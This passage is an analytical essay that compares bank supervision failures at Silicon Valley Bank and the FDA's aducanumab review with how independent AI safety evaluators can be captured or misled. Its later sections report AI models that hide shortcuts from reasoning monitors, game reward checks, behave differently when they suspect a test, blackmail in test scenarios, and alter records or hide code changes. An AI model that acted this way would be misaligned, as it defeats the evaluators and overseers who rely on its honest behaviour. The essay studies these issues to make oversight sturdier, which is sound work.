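Through regular contact with the bank, supervisors learned of the October changes to its assumptions within weeks. No rule required them to respond before the next scheduled review, and they planned to assess the changes in a review of several banks' liquidity at the start of 2023. The review team reached a preliminary view that the stress test was inadequate and needed an urgent finding, but the bank failed before the team could settle its recommendations.

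### How much of the delay came from talking to the bank

The clearest case of a softened finding is the enforcement action dropped in 2021. In February, the lead supervisor told the bank's managers to expect an action over information technology. Officials also considered lowering the bank's management rating, but they decided to do neither and to monitor its progress informally. The Federal Reserve reported that staff dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The bank received the early warning that the no-surprises norm requires, but it also learned that such a warning might not lead to action.

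The bank's cooperation also earned it some leniency. It had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, although a regulation required one. Supervisors could have cited a violation, but after consulting colleagues in Washington they chose not to, because the bank was actively looking for a replacement. This was reasonable for a month or two, but supervisors kept giving the bank credit for its search during eight months in which nobody did the job.

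But contact with the bank also made one finding harsher. In October 2022 examiners proposed leaving the bank's rating for interest rate risk at satisfactory. The bank then told them it expected its interest income to fall, after months of predicting that higher rates would increase it. Examiners met again in November and proposed a downgrade.

The supervisors planned to announce all the bank's ratings together in early 2023, so they did not tell it about this downgrade. In January and February they also raised concerns about how the bank managed its liquidity but not about how little it had. A strict no-surprises norm would have required them to share both conclusions immediately, so their private conversations with the bank's managers in its last months were less candid than the norm demands.

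Much of the delay came from conversations among officials. San Francisco supervisors usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating. The enforcement agreement had to pass through the San Francisco branch, two divisions in Washington and the California regulator, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it. The Federal Reserve concluded that this approach was too deliberative and too dependent on consensus. An AI evaluator could face similar delays even if the developer never asks it to wait, especially if several agencies must approve its conclusions.

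### Tarullo's and Bowman's explanations

Daniel Tarullo's July 2026 paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* traces failures like this one to incentives inside the supervisory agencies. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation as a governor after the 2008 financial crisis.

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failure directly, and outsiders struggle to interpret its balance sheet. Senior officials therefore can't easily tell whether a supervisor's alarm is justified, or whether a supervisor who raises no alarm has looked hard enough. Supervisors who fear that their superiors will overrule a downgrade have little reason to propose one. Superiors can also discourage formal action by demanding more proof. Tarullo argues that when superiors standardize supervisors' work to keep control, they may discourage the judgment that makes supervision valuable.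 Supervisors who follow checklists can miss the main danger and still burden the bank with unnecessary demands.

The record at Silicon Valley Bank supports much of this. Supervisory staff repeatedly told the 2023 reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof and show due process. No written policy required this, but staff sensed the change from internal discussions and observed behavior, and in some cases they took no action. The evidence on the formula for examination hours is more mixed. One person at the San Francisco branch called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff", but others told the Federal Reserve OIG that teams could request exceptions. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019, well above the recommended number.

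Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also thinks supervisors knew enough to act. In March 2026 she called Silicon Valley Bank's collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). In September she announced the first results of an external review of the collapse (Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*) and said they supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

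On October 14, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization*, Bowman (2026) connected the failure with her wider program of reform. In November she said again that supervisors had identified the bank's vulnerabilities but failed to address them in time, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). To fix this, she wants examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures, which is also the aim of the 2026 supervision rules.

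There is good evidence for this diagnosis too. People who spoke to the Federal Reserve OIG said that the large-bank team had concentrated on the bank's risk-management processes and given too little attention to its finances. The team had proposed an in-depth review of interest rate risk but prioritized governance and internal audit. It eventually scheduled that review for May 2023, but the bank failed in March. The large share of technology findings among the 31 fits the same pattern. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness from a bank trade association compared this style of examination to management consulting.

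But some of the findings about process were right. In November 2021 examiners criticized Silicon Valley Bank's stress tests, its assumptions about depositors and its plan for raising emergency cash. Sixteen months later the bank failed because depositors left and it could not raise cash. An examiner who regarded those criticisms as merely procedural would have had less to report. Bowman's call for speed is also hard to reconcile with her argument in May 2023 that examiners should have all the facts before they downgrade a bank. Officials delayed Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade in 2021 because they wanted more facts.

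Bowman's account better explains why interest rate risk received so little attention, while Tarullo's better explains why supervisors did not escalate serious findings they had already written. Tarullo's account is more worrying for AI reviews, because telling evaluators to concentrate on the biggest dangers would not help if they expected their superiors to reject their findings.

Neither the 2023 review nor its successor is fully independent. Federal Reserve staff carried out the 2023 review, which the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now criticizes as hurried and narrow. Bowman hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, for the new review. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the firm's connections with Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 loosening of bank rules that Bowman voted for.

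Senators have also asked Bowman about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. If these allegations are true, examiners have more reason to fear making an unwelcome finding than they had in 2021.

### Why failures give a distorted picture

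The Federal Reserve noted in 2023 that reviews after the 2008 crisis had also described supervisors who identified deficiencies but did not always demand swift correction. The problem is therefore older than the policies of 2018. Tarullo adds that the supervisory shortcomings before the 2023 failures continued under appointees of both parties.

Still, almost all of this evidence comes from banks that failed. US law requires an inspector general to review a bank's supervision when its failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. No comparable review follows when an examiner mentions a problem and the bank fixes it. Suppose examiners informally warn 100 banks about a weakness, 95 fix it and one of the other five collapses. Investigators will study the collapse and find an informal warning that did not work, but they will have no reason to study the 95 banks that fixed the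 weakness.

Tarullo also cautions against reading too much into the case studies because investigators know the outcome, which makes it easier to pick out the important warning from the other 30 findings. Statistical studies of bank supervision help correct for this because they include banks that survived, and they suggest that supervision reduces risk on average. The Silicon Valley Bank case shows how dialogue and delay can occur together, without establishing how often this happens.

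### The FDA, Biogen and aducanumab

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials to test whether the drug also slowed patients' decline. The company stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analyzed data that had arrived too late for the interim analysis. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on a placebo, but in the other they had done slightly worse.

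FDA staff had to interpret two contradictory Biogen trials. They met the company in June 2019 and agreed to work through the data together. There was a reasonable case for this, because Biogen had the data and knew how it had run the trials. But FDA staff were now helping to analyze evidence they would later have to judge.

The FDA and Biogen had an unusual amount of contact. Between July 2019 and July 2020 they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staffs of two House committees. (Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.) The investigators could not establish the full number because FDA staff had not kept proper records of many informal contacts.

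The FDA then had to brief a panel of outside advisers. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents. This time they spent months preparing a joint one, with some passages marked as the agency's view and others as Biogen's. In its own passages, the FDA called results from the favorable trial "exceptionally persuasive". One of the agency's statisticians thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked, but the statistician's review appeared as an appendix.

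The panel met on November 6, 2020. The FDA asked whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence of the drug's effectiveness, given everything else that was known. Ten of the 11 voting members said no, and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on June 7, 2021, for a different reason, which was that the drug removed amyloid. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the panel that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on the reason for the approval, and three of them resigned after it.

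The congressional investigators called the review "rife with irregularities". They criticized the missing records and concluded that the joint document inadequately represented disagreement within the FDA. They found that the agency had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval within about three weeks after an internal expert council responded unfavorably. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only on people in the early stages.

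The FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data. It said that talking to companies frequently is part of its job and in patients' interest, because it needs good information to make decisions. An internal review had found that the contacts exceeded the norm in some respects, but no evidence that they were inappropriate. The agency also said it had already begun changes in line with the committees' recommendations, which included recording all substantive contacts with companies and setting rules for joint briefing documents.

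Later evidence gives the agency's scientific argument some support. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. This makes it more plausible that removing amyloid helps patients, but it doesn't show that aducanumab did. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

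It is also unclear whether the close contact caused the approval. FDA leaders may have been willing to accept weak evidence for a disease with few treatments, and patient groups were pressing them to do so. If the FDA had recorded its conversations properly, investigators could have checked whether officials changed their views after talking to Biogen and which arguments persuaded them.

### Which features did the damage

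Weak escalation did the most damage at Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors had documented most of the important weaknesses by May 2022, and they had the legal power to demand more. But they had no deadline for taking stronger action on unresolved findings, so each new examination became a reason to wait for the next.

The informal interest rate warnings of 2020 and 2021 did harm mainly because supervisors did not make them formal when the bank failed to fix the problem. But the same kind of informal contact gave supervisors the information that led them to propose a harsher rating in November 2022.

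At the FDA, shared authorship did the most visible harm. A company can correct errors in a reviewer's report without helping to write it. After FDA and Biogen staff spent months writing the same document, readers had trouble telling how independent the agency's view was. The statistician's separate review limited the damage, because it gave the panel a full argument against the drug even though the main text favored it. This suggests an AI evaluator should worry less about how often it meets a developer than about who drafts its conclusions and whether dissenting staff can publish theirs. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 raises a similar problem.

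Missing records probably did not cause either failure. The Federal Reserve could date every open finding at Silicon Valley Bank, but its supervisors still acted too late. At the FDA, poor records mainly made it impossible to establish afterward whether staff had kept their independence, which hurt the agency as well as its critics.

Weak escalation would be the hardest of these faults for most AI evaluators to correct. They can keep better records and draft their own conclusions without anyone's permission, but they lack a bank supervisor's powers to escalate.

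## Whether reviewers come to favor the firms they review

The record on Silicon Valley Bank and aducanumab does not show whether officials had come to side with the firms. An official who favors a bank can leave the same written record as one who is slow or whose superiors keep asking for more proof. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing examiners who inspect the same bank, tracing where examiners work next, and asking inspectors about their attitudes. They have found a good deal of leniency, but much less evidence that the firms caused it.

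### Two examiners at the same bank

To measure leniency, researchers need to know how a different examiner would have rated the same bank. American law comes close to providing this comparison because many healthy state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners. The rotation follows a fixed schedule, so a bank can't arrange to see the more lenient examiner in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 through 2010.

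Federal examiners were much tougher. When a bank's overall rating changed, these were the examiners who had changed it:

| Federal agency in the rotation | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| FDIC | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| Both combined | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

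The gap was widest in the rating for management, which probably leaves examiners the most discretion.

Leniency may have been harmful. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Banks were also more likely to get into serious trouble later if state examiners had rated them much more favorably than federal examiners had. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with about a 40 percent higher likelihood of such trouble. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these findings don't prove cause and effect, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

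State examiners were most lenient where the local economy was weak. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap in leniency between its examiners and the federal ones grew by about half. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. It had no clear relationship with several measures of public corruption. In the more lenient states, fewer examiners went on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were trading leniency for jobs.

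This last result is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues use the share of a state's examiners who later found work in finance to measure both how good the examiners were and how much the prospect of a job might tempt them to be lenient. If banks hire the best examiners and the best examiners are tough, that toughness could hide the effect of a real temptation.

One finding does look more like capture. State examiners were especially lenient toward large banks, which pay state agencies higher fees. But the data do not show whether the fees explain the leniency, because large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily leave a state agency by switching to a federal charter.

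An official can evidently go easy on a bank without ever socializing with its managers. An AI evaluator whose government badly wants its own country's developers to win might go easy on them too, and restricting early feedback would not prevent that.

### The next job

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied job changes using 34,064 career histories of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking website. They reasoned that if regulators win private jobs by being lenient, fewer should get such jobs when their agency is cracking down. Instead, more regulators left for the private sector in the states and years with more severe enforcement, such as cease-and-desist orders.

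Lucca and colleagues think that demand for expertise explains this better. When rules are demanding, banks will pay for people who understand them. This "regulatory schooling" also carries a risk, because an official who expects to sell that knowledge has a reason to favor complicated rules.

The study compares whole agencies by state and year, so it could miss one examiner who goes easy on one bank. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, they caution against treating it as conclusive. They also found that agencies were having more trouble keeping staff. About 88 percent of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later, and the best-educated left soonest. Restrictions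 on later employment could worsen retention.

Research on individual decisions is less comforting. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant firms' applications. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. Unlike patent examiners, bank supervisors work in teams and need their superiors' approval for serious decisions. A small AI evaluator, where a few people may write the whole report, could be more like the patent office in this respect.

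Tarullo accepts that hopes of a job at a bank, or sympathy with bankers, surely affect some supervisors, but finds the simple versions of these accounts "not especially convincing as structural explanations". Banks want to hire analytically rigorous people, so a supervisor who wants a job at one has a reason to show rigor. Supervisors also know that an inspector general may publicly blame them if a bank fails. Tarullo has asked many of them why this threat doesn't make them tougher. They generally answered that a bank failure is very unlikely, while ignoring their leaders' priorities would hurt their careers immediately.

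### Coming to see things the firm's way

Cultural capture is harder to study, because it can affect officials who sincerely think they are serving the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argues that regulators can be influenced by things other than money and evidence. He says they more readily accept an argument from someone they see as one of their own, someone of higher status or someone they know socially.

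Kwak is careful about how much of this anyone can prove. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American agencies let banks hold less capital against complicated securities, and the Federal Reserve declined to check whether some mortgage lenders were obeying consumer protection law. These decisions looked like capture after the crisis, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad when officials made it, and there were respectable arguments that deregulation would make credit cheaper. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove. For instance, there is little data on how many regulators send their children to the same schools as lobbyists do.

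The best-known account from inside an agency is a 2009 report on the New York Fed by David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. The Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked him to find out what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Several staff members Beim interviewed believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so pursued problems less forcefully (Common Dreams, 2014). Managers made decisions by consensus, and layers of internal review weakened findings. One supervisor said they saw capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job (quoted in CU Times, 2014).

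Some of Beim's interviewees blamed sympathy with the banks, but others thought that the staff who dealt with the banks lacked seniority, training and confidence. This second explanation fits the evidence that the state examiners were less lenient where they had more training and experience. The interviews are valuable because the interviewees were there, but they were explaining a disaster in hindsight, and Beim had no comparison group of supervisors who had less contact with the banks.

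A later dispute at the New York Fed concerned a finding by Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and said it did so only because of her job performance. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published recordings she had secretly made at work. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

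For a 1992 paper in the *Journal of Public Policy*, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite surveyed government inspectors of Australian nursing homes to measure their outlook more systematically. They found that capture involved three distinct attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the practical problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and being reluctant to be tough. An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others. They found only limited support for the idea that the revolving door produces these attitudes, and concluded that capture depends more on the particular situation than on the structure of the regulatory system.

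An AI evaluator who has spent weeks on calls with a developer's engineers will probably sympathize with how hard jailbreaks are to fix, but can still report every one. The sympathy becomes a problem if the evaluator starts to rate a jailbreak as less serious because the engineers have worked hard to fix it.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the risk of capture in the OCC's supervision of large banks. The OCC had policies meant to reduce the risk, but the auditors found weaknesses in how it documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. They did not try to establish whether any bank had received a softer finding, but poor documentation would make such a finding difficult to detect later.

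### Former colleagues in AI evaluation

AI evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. So had Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Until then, Christiano had been a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

People also move from government to AI firms. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, signed the agency's first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Kelly left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up the body that became UK AISI, took advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

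There is no public evidence that any of these people softened a finding. Their moves show an opportunity for capture, but also how evaluators find people who understand the models. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because outsiders have little to examine. Researchers could compare 15 years of bank ratings on a common scale, but nobody could do the same for AI evaluators today, since they have no common scale and rarely publish drafts.

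Kwak's argument about group loyalty applies fairly well here. An evaluator may know a developer's safety staff from graduate school or an earlier job, and so trust them more than a stranger would. This may not always help the company, because safety staff sometimes want an outsider to tell managers what the staff have been saying for months.

### Who pays the evaluators

Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rule is sensible for a single review, but the evaluator still has an interest in getting the next contract.

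The best evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with 473 factories in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

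At least one AI developer has funded a test of AI models on condition of secrecy. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, along with a high score on the test. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, and nobody has shown that the funding changed a score. But readers of earlier descriptions of the test could not take the funding into account.

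Evaluators can also gain a stake in a developer's success without being paid. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published joint work on training models not to scheme. In their tests, the training cut o3's rate of covert misbehavior from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Apollo's expertise in scheming made it a natural partner, but it also tests OpenAI's models for scheming and may now find it harder to report that the training has failed. There is no sign of this in the joint paper, which was frank about the method's limits.

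### Access that a developer can withdraw

A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator next time, or delay access until the review matters less. Google DeepMind told *Time* magazine in August 2025 that it had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. This shows how little an evaluator can do when a developer leaves it out, though as far as anyone knows, DeepMind was not punishing AISI for a harsh finding.

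Before the 2008 crisis, some American financial firms could similarly leave a regulator by changing their charter. Agarwal and colleagues recount that the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous regulators had begun to look more closely at its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. According to Kwak, the office seemed to attract fee-paying firms by promising lax regulation. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was. Congress later abolished the office.

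This is probably the closest precedent in finance for voluntary AI testing. A bank that left one regulator had to accept another, while an American developer can refuse every outside evaluator unless its own safety framework or another country's law commits it to testing. There are also perhaps only five leading developers, so an evaluator that falls out with one loses a large part of its work, whereas an examiner who falls out with one community bank has hundreds of others to examine.

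The clearest documented concession is OpenAI's right to approve METR's GPT-5 report, though there is no evidence that this changed the report. Dependence on access has not always kept evaluators quiet. Eight months after Apollo advised against releasing an early Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was giving Apollo early versions of Opus 4.6. METR publicly reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and UK AISI described unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

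These cases show that an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill can still publish damaging findings, which rules out the strongest version of the capture claim. They can't show how many findings evaluators dropped or toned down before publication. But Anthropic's response to Apollo is encouraging, because it suggests that a harsh judgment need not end the relationship.

### Reviewers who are too harsh

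Discretion also allows reviewers to be arbitrary. The ratings of state-chartered banks depended partly on whether federal or state examiners had the turn to review them, and some of the federal downgrades may have been too severe. Agarwal and colleagues found no reduction in loan growth under the tougher federal examiners, so any excess severity did not visibly restrict lending, at least in the short run.

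Tarullo thinks banks are sometimes right to complain. Supervisors who work from a list of priorities may issue an MRA over a minor problem to show their superiors they are paying attention. They may also insist on what they consider best practice when a bank's own method works just as well. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by demanding a particular design for a filter when the developer has another way to block the same attacks.

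Firms can report overly strict examiners much more easily than the public can detect lenient ones. A bank knows at once when an examiner asks for too much, and it can complain to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. When an examiner asks for too little, the bank has no reason to object and nobody else knows. Tarullo contrasts this with pollution, where people living nearby can often see the results of weak enforcement fairly soon. A flaw in a bank's risk model may do no harm until the next recession.

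In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial real estate. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would hurt economic growth. Hardly anyone had a reason to tell Congress that the agencies were too lenient. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on commercial real estate loans.

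Complaints can therefore bias oversight even if they are all honest. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 judgments about a model, of which two are too harsh and two too lenient. The developer protests about the two harsh ones, and the evaluator's superiors correct them but leave the lenient ones in place. After a few reviews, the superiors will believe that their staff tend to be too harsh, and the staff will have learned that being too harsh gets them into trouble.

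Once a developer releases an AI model, anyone can try to break its safeguards, a check the public lacks with banks. A weakness that an evaluator excused may therefore come to light within days, though outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the evaluator had excused it or missed it. Outsiders also cannot repeat tests on a version without safeguards or inspect how a developer uses a model internally, so an evaluator could be lenient in those areas for a long time before anyone noticed.

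## How early feedback can make a safety test less reliable

Even an independent evaluator that is willing to be harsh can draw the wrong conclusion from a retest. If it tells a developer which prompts produced dangerous answers, the developer can train the model on those prompts. The model will then do better on the retest, but it may behave almost as badly when a user asks for the same thing in different words.

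After giving feedback, bank examiners can find new test material more easily than AI evaluators can. An examiner who finds errors in 50 loan files can pull 50 different files on the next visit, because the bank has thousands. An AI evaluator has to write new prompts, and writing good ones takes experts' time.

Early feedback can make a safety test less reliable even when the developer acts in good faith. In a normal repair, engineers collect the prompts the model failed on, write the answers it should have given, and train it further until it gives similar answers. The model may learn a general lesson, such as refusing to help with nerve agents, or a narrow one, such as refusing only when the request uses the evaluator's cover story. Both lessons produce the same score on the disclosed prompts, so neither the engineers nor the evaluator can tell from that score which one the model learned.

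### A test split in half

Suppose an evaluator has 400 prompts and randomly splits them into two sets of 200. The model gives a dangerous answer to 40 prompts in each set. The evaluator sends one set to the developer and keeps the other as a held-out test. The developer trains the model, and the evaluator runs both sets again.

| Half | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix | Reduction |
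|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 40 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 95% |
| Held-out | 40 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 25% |
| Both combined | 80 of 400 | 32 of 400 | 60% |

The held-out figure is the best guide to what users will find, since they will mostly write prompts the developer has not seen. The combined figure is not useful because it depends on how many prompts the evaluator happened to disclose.

The held-out result is also uncertain. The remaining failure rate is 30 out of 200, or 15 percent, with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) therefore runs from about 10 to 20 percent. The failure rate before the fix was 20 percent, so the fix may have done very little beyond the disclosed prompts.

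The evaluator can learn more by comparing results prompt by prompt. If the model now passes 10 of the 40 held-out prompts it used to fail, and fails none that it used to pass, luck is a poor explanation. If it passes 20 of the 40 but fails 10 new ones, the total number of failures has fallen by the same amount, but luck alone would produce a change that large about one time in ten. Using more prompts also helps, but halving the width of the interval takes four times as many.

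All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 200 held-out prompts were 20 requests, each reworded ten times, and all ten versions passed or failed together, the evaluator would have only 20 independent results. The interval would then run from about 5 percent to more than 35 percent. Evaluators should keep all versions of a request in the same half, or training on the disclosed prompts will raise the held-out score too.

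A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if the developer never sees a prompt. Suppose the developer submits ten versions of a fix, each with a true failure rate of 15 percent, and chance affects each score independently. The best of the ten will typically show a failure rate of about 11 percent. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, it will be reporting an improvement that is due to chance.

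The gap between disclosed and held-out results is sometimes small. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had trained on the public ones, but the leading models did about as well on both, probably because they had learned arithmetic. An evaluator can't assume that a model has learned safe conduct as thoroughly, and needs a held-out test to find out.

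### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic ran into the problem with one of its own tests, which places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several attempts to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

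They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation reduced the failure rate only to 15 percent. They then rewrote the training examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

On a retest, this would have looked like an almost complete repair. But the training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus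 4.5 in situations far from its training.

This result is more worrying for evaluators than the split test result. Anthropic had trained on new scenarios that resembled the test, so the test itself was technically held out, but its score was still misleading. An evaluator that keeps every prompt secret but describes the prompts' structure in detail could have the same problem, because a developer can now use a model to write thousands of similar prompts. In the worked example, even the 25 percent reduction might therefore overstate the improvement. The evaluator also needs some tests for the same fault in quite different situations.

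Training prompted by a failed test can still work well. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked little like the test, yet the resulting model also did better on the wider audits. The researchers think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak, but they avoided it here because they saw blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

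In these experiments, Anthropic ran its own tests on older and smaller Claude models. But the main result is easier to believe because the company was reporting a weakness in its own earlier training. After reporting substantial progress on the blackmail test, Anthropic did follow-up work in other simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

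### When the measure improves and the conduct does not

Held-out prompts do not help if the evaluator is measuring the wrong thing. Many evaluators look for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might write that it will make the program print the expected answer instead of fixing the fault. If the developer trains the model on that transcript, the model may stop taking the shortcut, or it may only stop mentioning it.

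The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives figures from a case of this kind. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. The report accompanies *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out Google's approach to safety for the model, released in October 2026.

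*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The model left 11.2 percent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

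In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

An evaluator that counted only the model's admissions would have reported a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse. Testing with new prompts would have given the same false result. To catch the worsening, the evaluator would have had to inspect the finished work, which is slower.

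### Models that suspect a test

Some models now often recognize when they are being tested, which also makes held-out prompts less reliable. Even if the developer has never seen a prompt, the model can recognize it as something an evaluator would write.

UK AISI has been tracking this in its pre-release testing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

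A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's audits suggest that it sometimes does. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

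*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to contain exploitable flaws.

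The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests understated how safe they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

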